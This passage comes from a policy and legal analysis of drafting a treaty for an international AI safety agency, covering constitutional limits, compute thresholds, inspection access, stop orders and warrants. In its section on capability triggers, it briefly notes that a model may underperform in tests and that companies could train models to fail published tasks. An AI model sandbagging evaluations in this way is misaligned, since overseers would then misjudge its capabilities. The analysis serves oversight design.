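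The Danish court upheld Article 235 because of its limits. The Council could use it only within the fields described in the rest of the treaty. The Council also had to act unanimously, so Denmark's government could veto any measure that went too far, and the court said it had to. The EU's Court of Justice could review the result, and Danish courts kept the right to declare an act inapplicable in Denmark in an extraordinary case. The German judges warned that an expansive reading of the article would not bind Germany. In ruling on the central bank, they relied on a provision of the German constitution written for it, and no such provision exists for an AI agency.

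An agency could copy the unanimity rule, but then a government suspected of hiding a training run could veto the measure aimed at it. Unanimity would suit slow additions to the rules better than emergency measures. The European precedents support a list of broadly worded powers, so a drafter can write "inspect data centres" without naming every room and record. They give much less support to a clause that leaves the powers unspecified.

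### Criminal law, force and military systems

The German court's list of sensitive areas, set out in the Lisbon judgment, includes criminal law, the use of force, the budget, family law and schools. An agency limited to the safety of frontier models would avoid family law and schools, but one that set rules for AI tutors would not.

The agency should have no power to define crimes or punish anybody. The treaty can still require each party to penalise secret training runs under its own law, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to pass penal legislation but lets them set the sentences. Penalties will then differ between countries, and a company may choose to train its models where the fines are low. A minimum fine in the treaty would reduce that problem, but the German court accepts common rules on criminal law only under restrictive conditions and for specific cross-border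 situations. An administrative fine would therefore be safer than a prison sentence.

The treaty should exclude the use of force equally clearly. Under German law the Bundestag must approve each deployment of the armed forces abroad, and the court held that no treaty can remove this requirement. A duty to "take all necessary steps, including military action" against an illegal data centre would conflict with that requirement. The agency's inspectors should be unarmed, and if an operator refuses to let them in, the national police should decide whether to force entry.

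The case for leaving out military systems is more political than legal. No European court has ruled on an international inspection of military AI, but governments already keep defence out of the EU's AI Act, and few would ratify a treaty without the same exception. The exception is also the easiest way to cheat, because a company could train a model under a defence contract and later sell it to civilian customers.

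To narrow that gap, the treaty should exclude only models that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, rather than every building or company that works for a defence ministry. A data centre with both military and civilian customers would remain open to inspection under managed access, and a model would lose the exemption once anyone offered it for civilian use. Each party could also report the total computing power in its excluded facilities without saying where they are. The agency could not check the figure on site, but could compare it with records of chip sales to see whether an implausible share of a country's chips had gone to military use.

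### A cap on financial duties

The German rulings on the euro rescue are the clearest guide on money. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 7 September 2011* (2011), on loan guarantees for Greece and other euro members, prohibit "imprecise budgetary authorisations". The Bundestag may not submit to a mechanism that could produce incalculable burdens without its prior consent. A treaty may not create a permanent mechanism that in effect makes Germany liable for other states' free decisions. The Bundestag must also keep enough influence over how the money is spent.

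A year later the court required certainty about a cap on Germany's liability. The treaty creating the euro area's permanent rescue fund limited each member's liability to its share of the fund's capital. Another article let the fund ask the remaining members for more if one failed to pay, and did not repeat the limit. In *Applications for the issue of temporary injunctions to prevent the ratification* (2012), the Federal Constitutional Court said the cap probably applied there too, but it still required binding confirmation of Germany's €190 billion limit. FIRSTonline reported that the final ruling in 2014 kept that limit, with any further money subject to parliamentary approval.

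An AI agency would cost far less. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. If an AI agency spent €400 million a year and split the cost among its members using the UN's current scale of assessments, Germany would pay about €23 million. The court would be unlikely to object to that amount, so the drafter needs to ensure that no unpredictable costs can be added to it.

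Compensation is the cost most likely to surprise the parties. Suppose the agency wrongly halts a run on 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. The idle chips alone would cost the company $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over 30 days. If the parties had to share that cost, each would be paying for an international body's decision, possibly one its own government had opposed.

The treaty could therefore fix a maximum annual budget and each party's percentage. It could also cap a party's other liabilities in any year, including compensation and other parties' unpaid dues, at the amount of its annual contribution unless its parliament agrees to more. In the example, Germany could not owe more than about €46 million a year without a parliamentary vote. The maximum could rise with a published price index, since parliament can foresee how such a formula works.

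A capped agency may run short of inspectors in a busy year, and a company with a large loss may not recover all of it. If an insurer would offer cover, insurance would help with compensation by replacing an unpredictable bill with a fixed premium. Voluntary contributions could pay for more inspectors, although the largest donors might expect favours. A levy on AI companies would be legally riskier, because the German court wants the Bundestag to decide on the overall burden that citizens bear. Each state could instead charge its own companies and pay its contribution from the proceeds.

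The agency may suspend the vote of a party that does not pay. The Federal Constitutional Court had misgivings about a similar rule in the rescue fund, because Germany could lose its influence and still be bound by the fund's decisions. The court accepted the rule because the Bundestag could always avoid suspension by setting aside the money.

### A sample clause

The draft below gives the agency a short list of powers. The right-hand column shows whether each line meets the German and Danish requirements and gives corrected wording where the line is too loose.

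| Draft text | Test |
|---|---|
| "The agency has only the powers listed in this article. The aims of this treaty give it no others." | This follows the German distinction between aims and powers. A court would still allow minor implied powers, such as renting offices. |
| "It may require parties to report all data centres above the size in Annex A, and all training runs above the threshold in Annex A, 30 days before the runs begin." | The field and the power are both clear. The annex should state size in operations per second, because a number of chips means less with each new generation. |
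| "It may inspect reported data centres, and other sites where it reasonably suspects an unreported run, together with the national authority." | "Reasonably suspects" leaves room for judgment, which the Danish court allows. "Other sites" could include a researcher's home, so the text should say "other data centres". |
| "It may instruct a party to halt a run for 30 days if nobody reported the run as required, or if the model meets the test in Annex B." | Parliament can foresee both grounds and the length of the halt. But the agency could renew the order indefinitely, so the text should allow only one extension. |
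| "It may adopt technical procedures for using these powers." | This line is the most likely to let the agency extend its own powers. A "procedure" could make companies install monitoring devices in every server. The text should add that no procedure may create a new duty for a party or a company. |
| "It may not impose criminal penalties, use or order force, inspect exclusively military systems, raise levies, or create financial duties above the limit in Annex C." | The exclusions cover the sensitive areas that an AI agency is most likely to touch. They also prevent anyone from treating these powers as implied. |
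| "The agency's interpretation of this article is not final." | This keeps the agency from judging its own limits, but only if the treaty names a court or tribunal that can overrule it. |

The annexes must be part of the treaty that parliament votes on. If the agency could write them after ratification, even a precisely worded article would leave the most important numbers blank. Changes to the annexes need their own approval rules.

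A closed list limits the agency's power. If a company found a way to train dangerous models on millions of home computers, the inspectors would have no right to enter the homes, and the states would have to act under their own laws or amend the treaty. A drafter who fears such gaps can add more powers before the states sign the treaty, as long as the text describes each one.

### Three ways to trigger the agency's powers

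Drafters must specify in Annexes A and B when the duties begin. They can use a fixed compute threshold, one the agency may move within a set range, or a test of what the model can do.

| Trigger | Sample wording | When a company can tell whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | "a training run above 10²⁴ operations" | Before training |
| Adjustable range | "a training run above a figure that the agency sets between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations" | Before training, once the agency has published the figure |
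| Capability test | "a model that completes at least three of the ten tasks in Annex B" | After at least part of the training |

A fixed threshold is the easiest to defend in court because parliament knows exactly what it has approved, but it goes out of date quickly as algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train when negotiators agree the text would take about 4 × 10²² three years later. If ratification took five and a half years, as it could with a German court case, the figure would be about 3 × 10²¹. The treaty could then enter into force with a threshold about 300 times too high for the models the negotiators had in mind.

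The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Ho and colleagues measured how well models released up to 2023 predict text. In 2025 another team led by Ho compared scores across many benchmarks and found somewhat faster progress. The same year, Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the gain appears only at large scale, so small models have improved much more slowly. If they are right, a low threshold will stay useful for longer than the calculation suggests. But even at the slow end of Ho's original range, the computation needed for the same performance falls by a factor of six in three years.

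A fixed compute threshold can exclude a model as capable as one it covers. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. That is well above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat Meta's model on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a third of the threshold.

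A company could also evade a threshold of 10²⁴ operations by dividing a run of 3 × 10²⁴ among four data centres, each performing 7.5 × 10²³. The treaty can cover split runs by counting all computation that contributes to one model, wherever it takes place and whoever owns the chips. But to enforce this rule, inspectors would have to link the sites through company records or network traffic, which is much harder than measuring the computation in one building.

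Companies also improve models after the main training run, for example by teaching them to use tools or check their own answers. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). They found that most raised benchmark scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. A rule that adds later training to the original total would barely raise that total, because a model that took 9 × 10²³ operations would still be below 10²⁴ after a further 1%.

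An adjustable range deals with part of this problem. The Federal Constitutional Court's Maastricht judgment, *Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 12. Oktober 1993* (1993), accepted a step-by-step move to monetary union in which each step depended either on conditions that parliament could already foresee or on further consent from the government, which parliament could influence. A threshold that moves between limits written into the treaty seems foreseeable in this sense, because parliament can assume the strictest figure when it votes. The Danish court's tolerance for discretion also supports this argument. The argument is stronger if the treaty also specifies when the agency may move the figure, for example after published evidence that a model below the threshold has passed a capability test.

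At a halving time of eight months, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 27 months of progress, and a hundredfold about four and a half years. But a treaty with a wide range would cover many more people, including university laboratories if the floor were 10²² operations, which 16 H100 chips could reach in about 18 days. Parliament has to accept that possibility from the start, and a court may ask whether the burden on small laboratories is proportionate.

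A capability test is closest to what the treaty is meant to prevent. It covers an efficiently trained model, a training run split between sites and a model that became dangerous through later improvements. However, nobody can apply it until a model exists, so it cannot give inspectors advance notice of a run. The result also depends on the tester's skill, the tools the model receives and the number of attempts, and a model may perform below its ability in a test.

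A clause that covers "models with dangerous capabilities, as determined by the agency" lets the agency decide how far its own powers extend. To be definite enough, Annex B would have to describe the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Companies could then train their models to fail the published tasks. The agency could keep the individual questions secret and replace them regularly if the annex fixed the type and difficulty of the tasks and an outside panel confirmed that each new set matched.

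Different powers should probably have different triggers. The duty to report a run and admit inspectors should depend on computation, with an adjustable range, because the agency needs to know about a run before it starts and reporting burdens a company little. A halt on safety grounds should depend on the capability test, because it burdens a company far more and requires evidence about the model itself. A dangerous model trained below the threshold could still go unnoticed until somebody tested it. To reduce that risk, the treaty could require companies to test a model of any size before release if it outperforms a reference model named in the annex.

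## Having national authorities carry out inspections and orders

A treaty can give the agency the power to inspect a data centre but leave it to national officials to provide access. The best guide to this arrangement is *98-408 DC* (1999), in which France's Constitutional Council reviewed the statute of the International Criminal Court. The Council examined three ways for the court's prosecutor to gather evidence in France. It accepted two and rejected the third, for reasons that can be turned almost directly into rules for AI inspectors.

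### What the Council accepted and rejected

Under the first method, the criminal court sends France a request, and French authorities carry it out under French procedure, including any search, seizure or questioning. If a fundamental principle of French law prohibits a measure, the statute allows France to decline to carry it out in that form, but France must consult the court. France can also withhold evidence that touches on national security and postpone some requests. In paragraph 36, the Council held that these rules together respected the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty.

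In paragraph 37, the Council also accepted a power for emergencies. The prosecutor could take certain investigative steps in France without securing French cooperation, but only if no competent authority was available to act on a request and a panel of the court's judges had first agreed.

In paragraph 38, the Council rejected the prosecutor's power to take witness statements and inspect public places without French authorities present, even when those authorities were available. It found that this power infringed the essential conditions even though the prosecutor had no right to use coercion.

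Drafters need to read paragraph 38 in French, because relying on the English translation alone could lead them to delete the emergency power the Council permitted and keep the everyday power it rejected. The translation describes a power to act "even where the national legal system is unavailable", which makes the Council appear to object to the emergency power it had just approved. The Conseil constitutionnel's original text reads "en dehors même du cas où", which means "even outside the case where". The Council's own commentary, Les Cahiers du Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire de la décision n° 98-408 DC du 22 janvier 1999*, confirms that the objection was to action taken when the national system was available.

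The rejected power was much less intrusive than a data centre inspection. The prosecutor could visit only public places, whereas AI inspectors would want to enter private buildings and copy company records. The Council would therefore very likely reject routine inspections without French officials. The Council referred specifically to French judicial authorities because the case concerned criminal investigations, so officials from a technical regulator would probably be enough for a safety inspection, though no ruling confirms this.

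The Conseil constitutionnel had already ruled on the limits of foreign police powers in France in *Décision 91-294 DC* (1991), on the Schengen convention, which removed border checks between several European states. In an urgent case, officers watching a suspect could follow that person into France without prior permission, but had to stop as soon as France asked, and at the latest five hours after crossing the border. Officers could also chase a suspect across the border after certain serious offences or an escape from custody. The Council accepted these pursuits because they were neither general nor discretionary. The officers could not apprehend anyone or enter homes or places closed to the public.

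Every data centre is closed to the public, so the Schengen ruling does not support letting foreign inspectors enter one alone. It might support a narrower power, such as measuring a building's heat from the street in an urgent case, if France could end the visit at any time. Without the urgency and the right to end it, the same visit would resemble the power the Council rejected in 1999.

The Schengen convention also offers a useful drafting device. It let each state declare how foreign officers could conduct pursuits on its territory, and the Council took France's declaration into account when it upheld the pursuit clause. An AI treaty could let a party declare, for example, that inspectors may copy records only while its own officials are present. Other parties would not have to accept the same limit.

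### An access ladder for data centres

These rulings suggest three forms of access. The agency should use the first unless the conditions for another apply.

| Form of access | Who does what | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Joint visit | National officials open the site and demand the records. Agency inspectors examine the chips and records with them. | Declared data centres and suspected sites |
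| National visit with agency observers | National officials carry out the examination. Agency staff watch, propose questions and report whether the answers are sufficient. | Areas where national security or a fundamental legal principle rules out a joint examination |
| Direct access | Agency inspectors act without national officials. | The state cannot act, and an independent panel has agreed |

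In a joint visit, the national official has the legal power and the agency provides most of the expertise. Few countries could staff an expert inspectorate. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A small country could meet its duties with a few trained officials if the agency employed the specialists.

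An observed visit is weaker, because a national official could examine the wrong servers, by mistake or on purpose. The treaty can reduce this risk by letting the observers choose the servers at random. If a secret run uses a tenth of the servers in a building and the observers pick 30, the chance that they miss every server in the run is about 0.9³⁰, or 4%. This assumes that an official can tell what a server has been doing by examining it, and that the operator does not stop the run when the visitors arrive.

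### Defining "cannot act"

The definition of "cannot act" determines whether direct access remains an emergency power. A possible clause reads: "A party cannot act if it has no national authority, if that authority states in writing that it is unable to carry out the request, or if neither the authority nor the foreign ministry replies within 24 hours. A refusal with reasons is not an inability to act. Direct access ends when national officials arrive."

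Silence is the ground most open to legal challenge of the three. A French court might find that an office that ignored a message was still available, so the clause requires the agency to contact the foreign ministry as well. The clause's last sentence, which lets the state take over at any time, is modelled on Schengen. The first ground gives parties a reason to set up their national authority promptly, although new members would need a few months to do so.

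Some negotiators will want direct access to extend to states that can act but refuse. They could cite paragraph 32 of the 1999 ruling, in which the Council let the criminal court take over cases from states unwilling to prosecute. The Council reasoned that a state deliberately evading its duties was breaking the treaty, and that the statute defined unwillingness exhaustively and objectively. The negotiators could also argue that in paragraph 38 the Council rejected the prosecutor's power only "in the absence of special circumstances", and that deliberate obstruction is a special circumstance.

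The argument is reasonable, but it applies the ruling too broadly. Paragraph 32 concerned which court may try a case, not whether inspectors may enter a French building against the French government's wishes. A power to enter would also achieve little, because a government that refuses entry can keep unarmed inspectors outside. The treaty should therefore set consequences for refusal and reserve direct access for states that lack the necessary authorities.

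The agency's director should not decide whether a state can act, because that would let the director set the extent of the agency's own powers. The criminal court's prosecutor needed judges' approval. An AI treaty could create panels of three independent judges, with one panel always on call, and require a written decision within 12 hours. For France or Germany in peacetime, the judges would almost never have a reason to approve direct access. Direct access would matter more in a country at war, or one where a cyberattack had paralysed the ministry. Even then, inspectors might need a judge's authorisation to enter private premises.

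### How nuclear and chemical inspectors gain access

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) access rules depend on the kind of inspection. Under the standard safeguards agreement in IAEA (2026), routine inspectors may access only agreed points in a nuclear facility and the records kept there. If the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection after consulting the state, but it needs the state's agreement to go beyond the usual locations. If they disagree, the IAEA's board can call on the state to act.

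The Additional Protocol of 1997 replaces much of this negotiation with short deadlines. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), the IAEA usually gives at least 24 hours' notice. The minimum is two hours if inspectors are already at a site and want to see another place on it. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* says notice can be even shorter in exceptional circumstances.

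Under IAEA guidance, the state may send officials to accompany the inspectors, but they must not delay or impede the work. If a state cannot provide access to certain locations, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means, without delay. Some routine inspections are unannounced, so the IAEA and the national authority agree beforehand how officials and operators will receive the inspectors. The AI agency could prepare for unannounced inspections by requiring each party to keep an official on call near its largest data centres.

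Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are slower because they allow for a dispute about almost everything. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the rules:

1. A state that suspects a violation names the site and explains its concern. The organisation's Executive Council can block an abusive or frivolous request within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters majority.
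2. The inspected state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at an airport or other point of entry.
3. No later than 12 hours after the arrival, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
4. The state must bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours of its arrival, or within 24 hours if the facility is a declared one.
5. If they disagree about where the perimeter runs, they may negotiate for another 72 hours at the site. The state's proposal then prevails.
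6. The state must provide access to the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival. At most declared facilities, the briefing before access may last no longer than three hours.
7. The team may inspect for up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

| Inspection | Minimum notice | Longest wait for access, counted from minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, unannounced routine inspection | None | No fixed wait |
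| IAEA, another place on a site during a visit | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| IAEA, most other Additional Protocol access | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Chemical weapons, challenge inspection of most declared facilities | 12 hours | 39 hours |
| Chemical weapons, challenge inspection of an undeclared site | 12 hours | 120 hours |

At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips need about 69 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. A company that started a run when the chemical weapons notice arrived could finish it 51 hours before it had to let inspectors into an undeclared site. Under the 24-hour rule, it would have completed about a third of the run by the deadline. With 100,000 chips, the run would take seven hours and could finish before either deadline, so the agency would have to rely on advance reporting.

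The Chemical Weapons Convention has a clause for constitutional conflicts. An inspected state must allow the greatest degree of access, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights, searches and seizures. It may not use this exception to hide a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. In an AI inspection, if an operator refused to let foreigners read a model's code, the state could offer a log of the chips' activity that national officials had checked. The inspectors' report must also assess how far the state cooperated, so any limits on access would be on record.

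An AI treaty could adopt this clause with few changes. Like the arrangement that the French Council approved in paragraph 36, it lets a state refuse a particular method but still requires the state to help.

### An inspection power that nobody has used

No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, and July 2025, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, which administers the convention. States instead asked the OPCW for ad hoc missions, including in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

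The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) explains that the secretariat may not initiate an investigation. A government must therefore openly accuse another and accept the diplomatic damage. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states tend not to use challenge inspections if the suspected violator has a powerful protector. An AI agency would face this problem from the start because the largest developers are based in the most powerful countries.

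One proposal would have inspections triggered automatically as well as by state requests. For example, if a declared data centre used far more electricity than its reported work required, the agency would have to inspect it without waiting for an accusation. This fits a closed list of powers if the annex specifies what is measured and how large the discrepancy must be. The trigger alone would not find undeclared sites, so the agency would also need data on chip sales and electricity supply.

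Practical obstacles can delay an inspection even when the law allows it. As of 31 May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 member states had not designated the points of entry that inspection teams would use. Twenty had given no usable information about inspectors' visas. The AI treaty could require each party to settle these details before it gains a vote.

### Carrying out a stop order

The sample list of powers lets the agency instruct a party to halt a training run for 30 days. The agency would send its evidence and instruction to the national authority, which would issue an order to the company under national law. The law implementing the treaty must give the authority this power, because otherwise the authority would have nothing to enforce.

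Stop orders can partly follow the same ladder as inspections. The authority would normally examine the instruction before acting. If the training run could finish before that examination was complete, the authority could impose a provisional halt of up to 72 hours and examine the evidence during the pause. Companies regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they can usually resume with little lost work, but they still pay for idle chips. At the rate used earlier for 100,000 idle chips, 72 hours would cost $14.4 million.

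The last step of the ladder should not apply to stop orders. In 1999 the French Constitutional Council accepted only certain investigative measures when national authorities were unavailable, and ordering a private company to stop lawful work goes much further. A direct order would also be hard to enforce in a country whose authorities cannot act. Such a power would fit better in an optional protocol.

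The Norwegian and Irish supreme courts have each considered a version of the question of how much freedom the national authority must have to refuse, and they focused on different things.

In October 2023 Norway's Supreme Court applied the exception that lets an ordinary majority approve slightly intrusive transfers of power. The case concerned ACER, the EU's agency for cooperation between energy regulators. Norway is not an EU member, so ACER cannot issue binding decisions there. Instead, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which supervises Norway's compliance with European market rules, adopts the decisions. It normally bases them on ACER's drafts and addresses them to Norway's energy regulator, which then issues decisions that bind Norwegian companies.

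The campaign group Nei til EU argued that this transferred real power, because the regulator had to carry out the decision and the Norwegian government could not instruct it to refuse. The court held that an ordinary majority had been enough, because the transfer was only slightly intrusive and covered a limited field of energy regulation. The judgment gives drafters a reason to address decisions to a national regulator, but it does not make every such decision minor. A power to demand records about declared data centres could plausibly count as minor. A power to halt a Norwegian AI company's main project is much more intrusive, and a cautious government would seek three-quarters of the votes unless the national authority had a real right to refuse.

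In the Irish case, Patrick Costello, a Green Party member of parliament, challenged Ireland's ratification of CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, which creates tribunals that can order a state to compensate foreign investors. In November 2022 the Irish Supreme Court ruled by four to three that the constitution did not permit ratification under existing law, because Irish courts would have had to enforce the tribunals' awards almost automatically.

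A larger majority held that parliament could remove the problem with an ordinary law, without a referendum. The law would have to let the High Court refuse to enforce an award that materially compromised Ireland's constitutional identity or its obligations under EU law.

*Costello* applies less directly to an AI safety agency, which does not act like a court as CETA's tribunals do, but the concern about automatic enforcement still applies. If Irish law turned every instruction from the agency into a binding order that no Irish body could refuse, a challenger would have a good argument against it. An Irish court should be able to set aside an order that conflicts with fundamental constitutional principles, even if it may not second-guess the agency's technical judgment.

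Together, the French, Norwegian and Irish rulings support giving the national authority a limited right to refuse. It could decline an instruction that exceeds the agency's powers, names the wrong operator, or violates a fundamental principle of national law. It could also decline if a halt would endanger people, for example because the same computers run a hospital's systems. The expected loss to the company would not be a ground for refusal. The authority would have to give its reasons within 24 hours and propose another way to contain the risk, such as disconnecting the model from the internet.

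If the agency disagreed, an independent panel could decide whether the state had broken the treaty. Its decision would bind the state under international law, but only the state's own authorities would give orders to the company. The company could keep training during the dispute unless the provisional halt stayed in force until the panel ruled. Extending the halt would reduce national discretion, so the panel would have to rule within a few days.

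### The EU AI Office as executor

EU members could ask the AI Office to carry out some of the agency's decisions. The Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary with access to the source code. If a company breaks its obligations or an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require changes, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the European market.

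The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, several times the cost of the 30-day halt in the earlier example. A government would also find it harder to pressure a single European office than its own regulator.

However, the AI Office could not carry out everything the agency might request. The Act's rules on general-purpose models do not give it a right to enter a data centre. The Office's market powers are also poorly suited to training runs, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Removing a finished model from sale does not undo the training, and a company could still use the model outside Europe. The EU would need new legislation before the Office could stop a run in progress.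 Competition law offers a precedent for entry, since it already allows Commission officials to inspect company premises with help from national officials.

Having only the Office carry out the agency's inspections and orders in the EU would tie the treaty more closely to the EU and strengthen the case for a two-thirds majority in Germany. Norway and the United Kingdom would need their own authorities in any case.

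Dividing the work would avoid most of these problems. The AI Office could evaluate models and examine company documents, and national authorities could handle site visits and stop orders. The treaty would refer only to "the authority designated by the party", so the EU and its members could change the division without amending the treaty.

### Warning time and governments that protect their companies

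When national authorities carry out an inspection, at least one more office knows about it in advance, and the warning can reach the operator. In the United States, under *Section 784.4*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives the IAEA's 24-hour notice through the government and informs the site in writing as soon as possible. The site can then prepare, with help from a government team if it wants, and identify information that inspectors should not see. This preparation has a legitimate purpose, but a violator could use the same hours to destroy evidence.

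Some evidence in a data centre can be removed much faster than the rest. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. An operator could copy it elsewhere in under two minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, then delete the local copy and the logs. Ten thousand chips fill about 1,250 eight-chip servers, which nobody could remove overnight unnoticed. If the operator had a day's warning, inspectors might still find the hardware but be unable to learn what it had computed.

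The agency can give national authorities less notice without excluding their officials. It could tell the authority a day ahead which region it plans to visit and name the site only two hours before the visit. National law would prohibit officials from warning the operator, and they would deliver an order to preserve records when they arrived. The treaty could also require large data centres to send tamper-evident activity records to a secure store throughout the year, so that deleting the local logs would achieve little. These measures protect against a leak, but a determined government could still warn its company.

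Rules about notice also cannot force a government to cooperate. A country with one leading AI company might delay an inspection because the company supports thousands of jobs or supplies the country's intelligence services. The treaty therefore needs deadlines and a consequence for missing them. It could give a party 24 hours to provide access to a declared data centre and 48 hours for a suspected one. In 48 hours, 10,000 chips running at the assumed speed would complete about 70% of a run of 10²⁴ operations.

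If a party missed the deadline without a permitted reason, the agency could draw an adverse inference, which means treating a disputed fact as true because a party withheld the evidence that would settle it. Suppose the agency has electricity data suggesting an unreported run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations. It would presume that the run had taken place and exceeded the threshold. The party could rebut the presumption by admitting inspectors or producing reliable records. Until then, the duty to halt the run would apply, and other parties could suspend exports of AI chips to it if the treaty provided for this.

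Nuclear inspections offer a partial precedent. In February 1993, North Korea refused the IAEA a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. In April, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council. The board could do this without proof of what was at the sites, but it could not force North Korea to open them.

The inference should apply only to the state's duties under the treaty. A company may have wanted to cooperate while its government refused, and it should not pay a fine because of an unproven fact. When the French Council approved the criminal court's procedure in 1999, it also noted that the prosecutor had to prove guilt and that the accused did not have to disprove it. A national authority that wanted to punish the company would need its own evidence.

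A powerful state may accept an adverse inference to keep its secrets, especially if its companies make their own chips. In that case the deadline would provide little more than an early, public sign that the state is not cooperating. Smaller states that depend on imported chips have much more to lose, so the remedy would work best against the parties least likely to be training the most capable models.

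## Obtaining judicial warrants for data centres and company records

If a state has 24 or 48 hours to let inspectors into a data centre, any judge involved must decide within that time. The European Convention on Human Rights protects company premises, but it sometimes allows a state to send officials in without a warrant if the company can obtain a thorough court review afterwards. Some national constitutions are stricter, and whether a warrant is needed also depends largely on what the officials do inside.

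### When officials need a judge

On 19 November 1985, French competition inspectors entered 56 companies at once and took away several thousand documents. They suspected road builders of rigging public tenders, and a 1945 ordinance let them search for evidence without a judge's approval. Three of the companies complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002) that Article 8 of the Convention, which protects the home, can also protect a company's head office, branches and other business premises.

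The court accepted that simultaneous raids were a reasonable way to stop evidence from disappearing. It still found a violation because the officials alone decided the number, length and scale of the inspections, and they entered without a warrant or a senior police officer present. An AI law that let inspectors visit any data centre as often as they liked would have the same weakness. Even if the law requires a warrant, it should therefore limit the purpose, frequency and length of visits.

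A state may do without a warrant if its courts examine the inspection properly afterwards. The Czech Republic failed this test in 2014 in *Delta Pekárny*, a case about a bakery suspected of joining a cartel. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2014), the Strasbourg court said that only an effective later review could make up for a missing warrant. Mondaq's *Dawn raids under Czech law violate right to respect for private life* explains that the Czech courts had not checked the grounds, scope or proportionality of the inspection. They later reopened the case, reviewed the raids and found them lawful, so the authorities kept their evidence after years of litigation. Mondaq's *Czech courts definitively upheld fines for the bakery cartel* reports that the companies' fine of 52.8 million koruna stood, more than 15 years after the conduct it punished.

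The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning in 2015, when the railway company Deutsche Bahn challenged three inspections that the European Commission had carried out without a warrant. Chillin'Competition's *On dawn raids and the ECJ's Judgment in Deutsche Bahn* (2015) explains that, under EU competition law, the Commission needs a judge's authorisation only if the company opposes the inspection, which Deutsche Bahn had not done. The judges considered it enough that the EU courts can review both the facts and the law afterwards.

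Later review alone may not satisfy Strasbourg in every case. The Chillin'Competition commentary points out that a court can have the power to review everything and still review it lightly. In *Delta Pekárny*, the Czech government defended its law by comparing it to the EU's rules on inspections. The Strasbourg judges appeared to accept the comparison but still found a violation, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Dawn raids and human rights* (2016). A new AI agency would be in a weaker position than the Commission, which has decades of case law to draw on, so the agency would be unwise to rely only on later review.

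### Entering and searching in Germany

Germany's Basic Law requires a judge's order for a search, except in urgent cases. In October 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a case in which the local chamber of crafts wanted to inspect a dry cleaner. It held that the constitutional protection of the home extends to business premises, but that officials who enter a business to look around during working hours are not searching it. They need no warrant if a statute specifically allows the visit and states its purpose, object and extent, if the visit is necessary for that purpose, and if they come when the premises are normally in use. In later cases the court described a search as a targeted effort to find something the occupant does not want to disclose.

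Counting the racks in a server hall would probably be an entry, and going through a manager's emails would be a search. Reading activity logs could be either. If the law requires every large data centre to keep a log of its computations and show it on demand, an inspector who reads that log is checking a record the operator must disclose. An inspector who suspects that the log is false and looks for the real one on other servers is conducting a search. A drafter can therefore reduce the number of warrants needed in Germany by writing detailed record-keeping duties. The court might object if the duties were so broad that they covered everything a search would find.

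Germany's new AI inspection law follows the same distinction. The government adopted a draft on 10 February 2026 that, according to Technology's Legal Edge, allowed unannounced and remote inspections. The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June. Its amendments, listed in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), did not change the section on inspection powers. The Bundesrat agreed on 10 July, and the law took effect the day after its publication on 28 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026).

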